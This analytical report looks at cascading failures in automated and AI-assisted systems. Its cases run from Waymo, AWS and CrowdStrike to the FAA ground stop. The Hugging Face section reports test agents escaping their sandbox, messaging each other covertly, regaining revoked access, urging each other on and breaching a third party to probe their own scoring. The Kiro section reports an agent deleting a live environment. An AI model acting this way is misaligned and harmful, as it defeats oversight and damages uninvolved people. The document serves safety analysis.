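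*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by Ahmed, Anni and Rony, applies the idea of a failure cascade to people working with AI. It sorts problems from earlier research into six groups: misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear responsibility, lost ability, conflicting goals, and anxiety. These problems can trigger each other. For example, an overloaded person takes shortcuts and trusts the AI too much, then loses skill through lack of practice. Ahmed and colleagues therefore warn against fixing one problem in isolation, since a detailed explanation meant to make a decision clearer can overload the person reading it.

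The warning is useful, but they acknowledge that the strength and direction of these links remain largely untested. Someone could also use a diagram with so many possible links to explain almost any failure after it happened. To make it useful for prediction, researchers would have to measure, for example, workload and reliance in the same people over several months and see which changes first.

After reviewing 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that an agency should have to show that its proposed oversight works before relying on it. A hospital could test this by giving its doctors a set of cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and comparing their results with and without the model. It would need to repeat the test after each significant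 update to the model.

### Driverless cars and remote help

In Tempe, Uber relied on a person behind the wheel to correct its software. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The software drives, and it can request advice from a person at a remote centre when a situation is unclear.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87–99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent, which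 is some evidence against the idea that driverless cars merely move risk to the drivers around them.

Kusano's team works for Waymo, but its crash data came from reports that the company has to file with a federal regulator, so outsiders can check them. Human crash rates are less certain because people often don't report minor crashes. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over this distance at the average American rate. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence of a reduction in total harm than anything available for Uber's test cars.

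On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to the remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that some waited too long for an answer. Stationary cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

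Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 10. A power cut raises the number to 40, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes to reach the front. The staff are normally idle half the time, but they cannot keep up because the power cut causes all the cars to need help at once. This is a common-cause failure of oversight, even if every car and employee does what the company intended.

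Human taxi drivers would have been slow that evening too, but each could have decided when to cross. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote staff had corrected the cars rather than simply telling them to go ahead.

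## AI agents with access to live systems, 2025–2026

Waymo's software can ask a person for advice, but each copy drives only one car. Companies have begun to give AI agents access to databases, servers and internal networks, where a single action can affect many other systems. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live service, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a safety test.

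### AI on Perrow's grid

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classified the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, in the same cell of Perrow's grid as universities. It was complex because nobody could reliably predict how a large model would respond to new input, and loosely coupled because few products connected models to each other. They expected future models to become tightly coupled as companies linked them to other systems, which would put them in the same cell as nuclear plants. One of their examples was a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering. They suggested loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation.

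Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, had already called many AI applications tightly coupled, because programs that trade shares or defend networks act too fast for people to step in. He made an exception for uses such as risk scores in criminal sentencing, where courts act slowly enough for someone to notice an error. The two papers are consistent if a position on the grid describes a particular use of a model rather than the model. The same model can run a command directly or write it for an engineer to read.

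Four features of AI agents push a system towards the dangerous cell:

| Feature | Effect on complexity | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | The agent can link systems that nobody planned to connect | No person has to act between a decision and its effect |
| Speed | Staff can follow only a summary of events | Errors pile up before anyone responds |
| Shared models | Unrelated services can fail on the same input | The substitute may fail along with the original |
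| Chains of agents | Errors change form as agents restate them | Each agent builds on the previous one's output at once |

Bianchi and colleagues point out that a model that works faster than a person makes more errors in the same time, even if its error rate is no higher. Suppose an engineer takes 60 actions an hour, an agent takes 3,000, and both get 1% wrong. If someone takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the engineer will have made 0.1 errors on average and the agent five.

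Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's grid: availability, because almost anyone can obtain a model, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Like Perrow, they placed technologies on the grid by judgement so, like his, their conclusion that an accident is "only a matter of time" is weak because it gives no rate.

### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, relying on four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that this had caused a long outage, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account.

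| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error": the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users configure what it can do |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
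| Other incidents | Staff said a second Amazon AI tool had also been involved in an outage | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

Amazon said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and called AI's involvement a coincidence. Whether or not Amazon is right, the engineer's permissions were broad enough to let an agent disrupt a live service, and no colleague had to approve the action first. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a safeguard against harmful changes by either engineers or agents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives advice that suits this dispute, recommending that investigators look at the properties of a system near an accident instead of searching for a root cause.

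Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same change, but this doesn't show how often people would make it. An engineer fixing a small fault might be less likely than an agent to delete the whole environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side gave error rates per change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Kiro increased risk or only moved it. Risk also depends on the number of changes, and Amazon reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

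The phrase "user error" may make the engineer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since Amazon decides what permissions its staff have and which changes need review. But the incident was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because it affected one service and a senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

### The Hugging Face breach

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it turns some safeguards off during testing to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this test itself became a hazard.

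OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so they used an internal package service, and many used the same credential. According to OpenAI's technical report, this service was partly a safeguard, because it saved agents from contacting public sites directly. But the service could reach the internet, and agents could leave messages for each other on it. The same component therefore supplied software, provided a possible way out of the sandbox and let agents communicate. Perrow blamed this kind of overlap for interactive complexity. Maas had warned in 2018 that safeguards built into AI systems could cause accidents by adding parts that interact.

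| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but its significance was not clear to the leaders handling the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff traced it to the test and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from the agents put the package service out of action | Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
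| 8 July | Agents created a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the breach |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data.

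OpenAI also invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Those 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

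Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. They soon worked out the required answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

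Messages from other agents also weakened the limits that some agents had set themselves. One agent paused after noting that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It continued after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The test mainly harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. This harm was additional, because a properly contained test would not have touched the company. Such tests may still reduce total harm if they lead to better safeguards before release.

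OpenAI already had monitoring programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and using it to improve its detection of such behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened at NASA before the Challenger launch. But staff underestimated the accurate alert on 27 June, so the new rule would have stopped that test only if someone had graded the alert as severe.

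The six weeks of warnings make the breach resemble Hopkins's account of Three Mile Island, in which one part of an organisation had useful information that never reached the people who needed it. The safeguards failed differently from those in the earlier accidents because the agents were searching for a way through, which made them likely to find weaknesses that would rarely matter by chance. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal. That should help, but multiplying the controls' failure rates won't show how much.

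METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and covered mostly 7–13 July, leaving out the earlier training and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

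### How errors spread between agents

Researchers have measured how readily agents accept each other's mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in groups of cooperating agents and counted how many came to repeat it or rely on it. The share at the end depended on who could read whose messages:

| Layout | Agents that adopted the false statement |
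|---|---|
| One central agent connected to the others | 100% |
| Agents throughout the group connected to each other | 98% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 92% |
| Layers, with contact within each layer too | 82% |

Their model resembles the branching process used for power cuts. Let β be the chance that one agent's message makes a reader adopt the falsehood in a given round, and δ the chance that an agent holding it drops it. A small error initially grows if

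βρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k. For the group without a centre, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If each agent read four others, βρ would be 1.48. Since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the falsehood would spread at first even if every agent forgot it after each round. A designer would have to reduce the number of connections or make agents harder to persuade. In a one-way chain without feedback, ρ is zero, so the formula gives no warning of an error that simply passes down the line.

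Xie and colleagues added a layer that checked messages between agents, which kept a falsehood the researchers had planted from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. Because they planted the error, their results show how far a falsehood can spread but not how often agents produce one.

A group can also correct errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between handovers in which the receiving agent repeats an error, corrects it, or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to faulty input and used this to predict how errors would affect a group's final answers. Across six ways of organising the agents, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.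 This suggests that developers can learn a good deal about a system by testing single agents, if the tests include mistakes from other agents. All the agents used Qwen models, and the tasks were knowledge and reasoning questions, so the method may work less well for agents that change live systems.

Some experiments may exaggerate how much errors spread between agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip using information that contained planted errors. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the model that scored the agents treated it as the reporting agent's own. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in their controlled tests by not counting statements that an agent explicitly rejected.

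### Whether a second model is an independent check

Companies often ask a second model to check the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes by comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement on wrong answers was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using two of the best models may therefore not provide much diversity.

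Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often two models make the same mistake, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, comparing each pair's rate of agreement with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. For a company relying on a second model, though, a shared mistake is equally harmful whether it comes from similar training or a tempting wrong answer.

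A hypothetical example shows how this weakens a check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and a person reviews every disagreement. If the second model were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, and chose among three wrong answers at random, it would repeat about 3.3 of the 100 errors on average. Suppose instead that it fails on half of the questions the first model got wrong and, as in the first dataset, picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 30 errors. The check is still worth having because it catches the other 70, but it misses about nine times as many errors as it would if the models failed independently.

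Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since weaker models had as many votes as the best one.

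*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, this one found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. Both results can be right, because this study tested small models on a different kind of question.

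Shared errors also affect who is harmed. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, it would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poorly qualified, and careful human recruiters would reject many of the same people, so the gap does not measure unfair exclusion. But an applicant whom one model underrates cannot count on the next employer's model to rate them higher.

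A check is more independent if it uses different evidence. A program that runs an agent's code, or looks up a figure in the original records, can expose an error that two models share. For an agent with access to live systems, such a program is usually a better use of money than a review by a similar model.

### Costs and limits of four safeguards

| Safeguard | Cost | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
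| Approval before an action | Staff time and delay | Harmful actions that look reasonable, and users who turn approval off |
| Narrow permissions | Set-up work, and legitimate tasks the agent cannot finish | Damage within the permitted area, and security flaws that give the agent more access |
| Reversible actions | Backups, storage and slower deletion | Leaked data, and messages or payments that nobody can take back |
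| Rate limits | Slower work, especially at busy times | A single destructive action |

Human approval of an agent's actions works best when there are few actions to approve. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, a reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on them and will probably start to skim, as the research on human oversight suggests. If only three of those actions are hard to undo, the reviewer can check just those, spend ten minutes on each, and finish in half an hour. The company then has to classify the actions correctly, because a harmful action wrongly listed as easy to undo gets no review.

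Narrow permissions would have been the simplest protection in the Kiro case, because an agent without the right to delete a live environment cannot delete it, whoever made the mistake. But permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. They gave less protection at OpenAI, where the agents exploited software flaws to gain access that nobody had given them.

Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that reviewers miss. If AWS's system had disabled the old environment for a day before deleting it, engineers could probably have switched it back on in much less than 13 hours. But some actions can't be reversed. For example, a backup could not have recalled the private code that agents copied from Hugging Face.

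Rate limits give people time to notice a problem. In the earlier example, slowing the agent from 3,000 actions an hour to 300 reduces the number of errors it makes before anyone notices from five to 0.5. A limit might also have prevented the 4 July outage, which was caused by heavy traffic, but it would not have stopped Kiro, because a single deletion was enough to do the damage. A limit also has to cover the whole group of agents. The 70,000 messages and files at OpenAI came to about 58 per agent over five days, so a per-agent limit strict enough to stop the message board posts would have blocked most ordinary work too.

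## Automated infrastructure and the outages of 2024–2026

Long before companies gave AI agents access to live systems, they let simpler programs install updates, replace failed servers and redirect traffic by fixed rules. These programs do most of this work better than people could. A security firm can protect millions of computers against a new attack within minutes, and a cloud company can replace a broken server before customers notice.

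The remaining risk moves into maintenance. A technician who installs a bad update by hand will probably notice after breaking one or two machines, but an automatic updater can send the same mistake to every machine at once. Automatic repair is hardest when something else has already failed, and engineers rarely get to test it under those conditions.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already received it often crashed again when they restarted, so staff had to repair many of them one by one.

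According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made Falcon try to read a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so its error crashed the whole computer. A checking program should have rejected the update, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21.

Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not the frequent updates that defined which threats it looked for. CrowdStrike sent those updates to everyone at once because attackers move quickly. If it had tried the faulty file on 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. It now releases such files in stages, which leaves the last customers without the newest protection for a little longer.

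### Amazon's empty address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* dates the company's largest recent outage from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software engineering, reported that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop.

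The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB's machines change constantly, so AWS had automated the upkeep of its addresses. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes a "planner", which watches how busy the machines are and writes plans for sharing out the traffic, and an "enactor", which puts the plans into effect. AWS ran three enactors so that the work could continue if one failed. That night, two of them got in each other's way:

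1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The planner meanwhile wrote newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one that the slow enactor had just put into force.

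The main record was now empty, so programs could not find the database. The deletion also prevented any enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to restore the record by hand. Programmers call such a fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS called this one "latent" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), meaning that it had been in the system all along. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a later talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that the enactor had been slow to obtain a lock, which helps coordinate the enactors.

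The failure fits the pattern Perrow described, since the race required more than one enactor. Running a single enactor would have prevented the race but left AWS without a spare. The better remedy is to make each enactor check again immediately before it overwrites anything, and to stop the clean-up from deleting a plan in use.

Engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m., but more than 80% of the outage was still to come because the recovery overloaded other services. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a "lease" on each of its physical machines and uses DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the program that manages the leases tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

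Suppose such a manager can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after a minute. If 60,000 machines need a lease at the same time, the first 6,000 get one. The other 54,000 attempts expire and rejoin the queue. If the manager still spends time on the expired attempts, the retries will also have expired by the time it reaches them, so it works at full capacity without renewing any more leases. If engineers let in only 5,000 machines a minute, all 60,000 would have leases in 12 minutes. Waymo's remote staff also had a long queue during the San Francisco power cut, but each of their answers freed a car.

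AWS had no established procedure for this situation. According to *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (Bellew, 2025), the first selective restarts began at 4:14 a.m. and the leases returned at 5:28. The next bottleneck was a backlog of network settings. New servers started before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks, which took them out of service and later put them back. This reduced the capacity available to customers until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

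The Pragmatic Engineer notes that AWS did not explain why the recovery took so long. The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff, but this is conjecture, because nobody has shown that those people would have fixed it sooner. AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the race condition. Its account does not mention AI, and the outage came two months before the Kiro incident. The automation clearly moved risk from routine address changes to a rare conflict between programs. Whether it increased total risk is unknown, because there is no record of how often people would have made mistakes with the same volume of changes.

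### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The next failure began when someone replaced a telephone line. L3Harris, a defence and technology company, runs the telecommunications network that carries radar and radio signals for the FAA. Some of its lines are copper, which telephone companies are retiring. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the provider had forced the FAA to move a radio site at El Dorado, Arkansas, to fibre. The work required a device from Juniper, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to translate between the old and new parts of the network.

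FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes it at length. The times and the details about Amarillo, Texas, come from earlier FAA statements in MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | An L3Harris technician tries to install the device at El Dorado, fails, and suspends the work |
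| About the same time | L3Harris replaces similar equipment at a radar site in Amarillo |
| 13 November | The technician returns and struggles again. He does not know that the main fibre line has a fault, which keeps the device from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through" |
| About 3:30 p.m. Eastern time | Messages flood the network through a backup copper line, at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds |
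| Later that afternoon | Radar and radio become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stops departures nationwide |
| 8:15 p.m. | Traffic resumes after L3Harris has blocked both sites from the network |

That is only 200 to 250 attempts a second, but many of the network's Cisco routers were about 25 years old and could not handle the load. Both the controllers' main lines and their backups were affected, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The flood had entered the network through the backup line at El Dorado, and the backups at the centres did not protect against it because they were part of the same network.

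L3Harris did the work on a busy Friday afternoon. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, Duffy told senators that his department had expected such a remote site to have little or no effect on air traffic. FAA technicians took no part because they maintain only equipment the agency owns. Duffy also said that the L3Harris technicians at the site were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems. Nobody there could easily see how the new device was affecting a control centre hundreds of miles away.

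Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although not all because of the ground stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* puts the three-day total at more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, Travel Noire reports. The ground stop was a safeguard that caused certain, large-scale disruption for passengers in order to avoid a small chance of a collision. Some radar and radio kept working throughout.

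### Competing accounts and unfinished investigations

Everyone involved agrees that messages flooded the network. They disagree about whose mistake allowed it.

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | A bad installation and a bad configuration, together with a faulty fibre line, exposed a "design flaw" in the network |
| Duffy, Transportation Department | L3Harris configured and placed a sound device wrongly, so data circulated in a loop |
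| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| HPE, maker of the new device | The device worked as L3Harris had configured it, and is not a router |
| Cisco, maker of the old routers | L3Harris enabled a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and was slow to detect the instability |

L3Harris (2026) published its explanation the evening before Bedford testified. Cisco declined to comment publicly, but its internal analysis was that devices with this feature switched on belonged at the centre of a network rather than at its edge, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, likewise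 said the feature was unnecessary for the device's purpose.

These accounts contradict each other less than the companies' tone suggests. Two devices can be "incompatible" in one configuration and work well together in another, which is what Duffy and Cisco say about these two. L3Harris chose the configuration and ran the network, so it had the best opportunity to discover the bad combination before 13 November. The FAA had a part in testing new equipment and was supposed to supervise the contractor, and Duffy conceded that it should have supervised it better.

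L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change to fix the problem, and some reports took this to mean the maker of the new device. HPE said it had received no such request. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the request went to Cisco, which would fit both companies' statements.

Bedford told Congress that the flaw had gone unnoticed until three elements "combined exactly at the same time" (Burke 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). That sounds like one of Perrow's normal accidents, but Hopkins's explanation of Three Mile Island, in which an organisation already has the information it needs, fits at least as well, because there had been warnings. The first installation had failed three weeks earlier, and a test of the fibre line would probably have shown why. In November 2009 a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had also disrupted air traffic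 across the country, and the FAA found that a system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had not worked.

Officials also relied too heavily on past experience. Duffy said L3Harris had done such work thousands of times, but most of those jobs did not involve this device, which had gone into service at 68 other sites. Even if all 68 installations were trouble-free, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.3% at 95% confidence, or about 155 failures among the 3,600 devices the FAA planned to install. The record at those sites may also overstate the device's reliability, since the equipment at Amarillo had seemed to work for about three weeks before it contributed to the flood.

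The FAA disabled the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar devices, then paused new installations and turned off the existing devices. It went back to the old Cisco routers, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). This was a reasonable emergency measure, but the old routers had become unstable, and the FAA cannot wait indefinitely if telephone companies keep retiring the copper lines.

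By early December no investigator had published a final report. The FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis, and Senate Democrats had asked it to identify the device and explain why it failed. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. He accused the company of withholding its network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. The logs should help establish what the technician could see and whether the device would have flooded the network if the fibre had been sound.

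### The claim that AI caused the outages

No investigator has found that AI caused the ground stop. Bedford said the day after the stop that there was no evidence of anything AI-related (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). None of the later accounts attributes the stop to AI.

The suspicion arose because other organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, had outages at about the same time. Several officials proposed a common explanation. AI tools now find security flaws in software much faster than people did, so companies have to install more patches, and sooner. A poorly tested patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption (CNA, 2026).

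The first part of this argument is well supported. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. If each fix had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installed 60 of them would have about a 6% chance of at least one such failure, and one that installed 1,200 would have about a 70% chance. The real increase is probably smaller, because Microsoft combines many fixes in one update and few organisations use all its products. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without a full testing cycle.

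The evidence that this mechanism caused particular outages is much thinner.

| Disruption | Stated cause | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Installation of network equipment | No evidence |
| Microsoft | An earlier upgrade of network capacity | The company said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI" |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware, unrelated to a cyberattack | Conjecture |
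| NSA | Patching a flaw found with heavy help from AI | Stated by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence |

Mother Jones reported that the NSA's internal communications outage was the only recent one that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Clayton's statement makes it likely that AI contributed to that outage, but he made it in a television interview, and it does not establish whether the patch was defective, whether staff had rushed it, or whether a month of testing would have prevented the outage. The companies' explanations are also unaudited. Microsoft and JPMorgan know their own systems best, but both would rather admit to an ordinary mishap than to a security problem.

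The ground stop fits the patching theory especially badly. L3Harris was replacing a line that a telephone company had decided to retire, not rushing to close a security flaw, and had first tried to replace it more than three weeks earlier.

Outages can cluster by chance, although Mother Jones also described a widespread belief that these were too strange to lack a common cause. If 40 unrelated outages a year were large enough to make national news, the chance of at least one calendar week with four or more would be about 34%. With 20 a year, it would be only about 3%. The strength of the chance explanation therefore depends on the yearly number of such outages, which nobody in this debate has supplied. People also pay more attention to outages just after a big one, which makes a cluster look denser than it is.

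According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, some operators of government sites in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline in October because they doubted that they could patch weaknesses researchers had disclosed in PHP before attackers arrived. PHP is a programming language that runs a large part of the web. The weaknesses clearly led to the disruption, but the operators chose it as a precaution, and no patch had failed. Reuters described the weaknesses as part of a stream of discoveries made possible by AI, but did not establish how much AI contributed to finding them.

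### Patching quickly or waiting

Leaving a flaw open carries a risk too, and it may fall on different people. If a hospital's patch fails, patients may lose appointments for a day. If attackers get in, they may also steal records or stop treatment for weeks. An organisation should skip part of its testing only if

e × B > d × O,

where e is the chance of a break-in while testing continues, B is the cost of a break-in, d is the extra chance of an outage from skipping the tests, and O is the cost of that outage.

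Suppose a break-in would cost a company 20 times as much as an outage, and skipping a week of tests adds a one-in-200 chance of an outage. Rushing the patch is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that week exceeds 0.005 ÷ 20 = 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If attackers are already using the flaw to break into one company in 100 each week, the chance of a break-in is 40 times the threshold, and the company should patch at once.

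Attackers are known to use only a small share of flaws. VulnCheck, which tracks them, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of attackers using 1,363, or 1.4%. If a flaw had only a 1.4% chance of being one of those, the company testing the patch would face a risk of 0.014% for the week and should finish its tests. The 1.4% is a rough guide, because some attacks go undetected and attackers may take up other flaws later. But it suggests that rushing every patch would cause many outages in order to fix flaws that attackers would never have used.

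AI may change the calculation by raising e. Working out how to exploit a flaw once took an experienced person weeks or months, but the experts in the Reuters report said AI models could now do it in hours. They disagreed about how many attacks would follow. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, argued that AI tended to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. In the PHP case, the security firm Hunt.io had seen aggressive attempts but no working attack tool by the second day, while Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had heard anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins.

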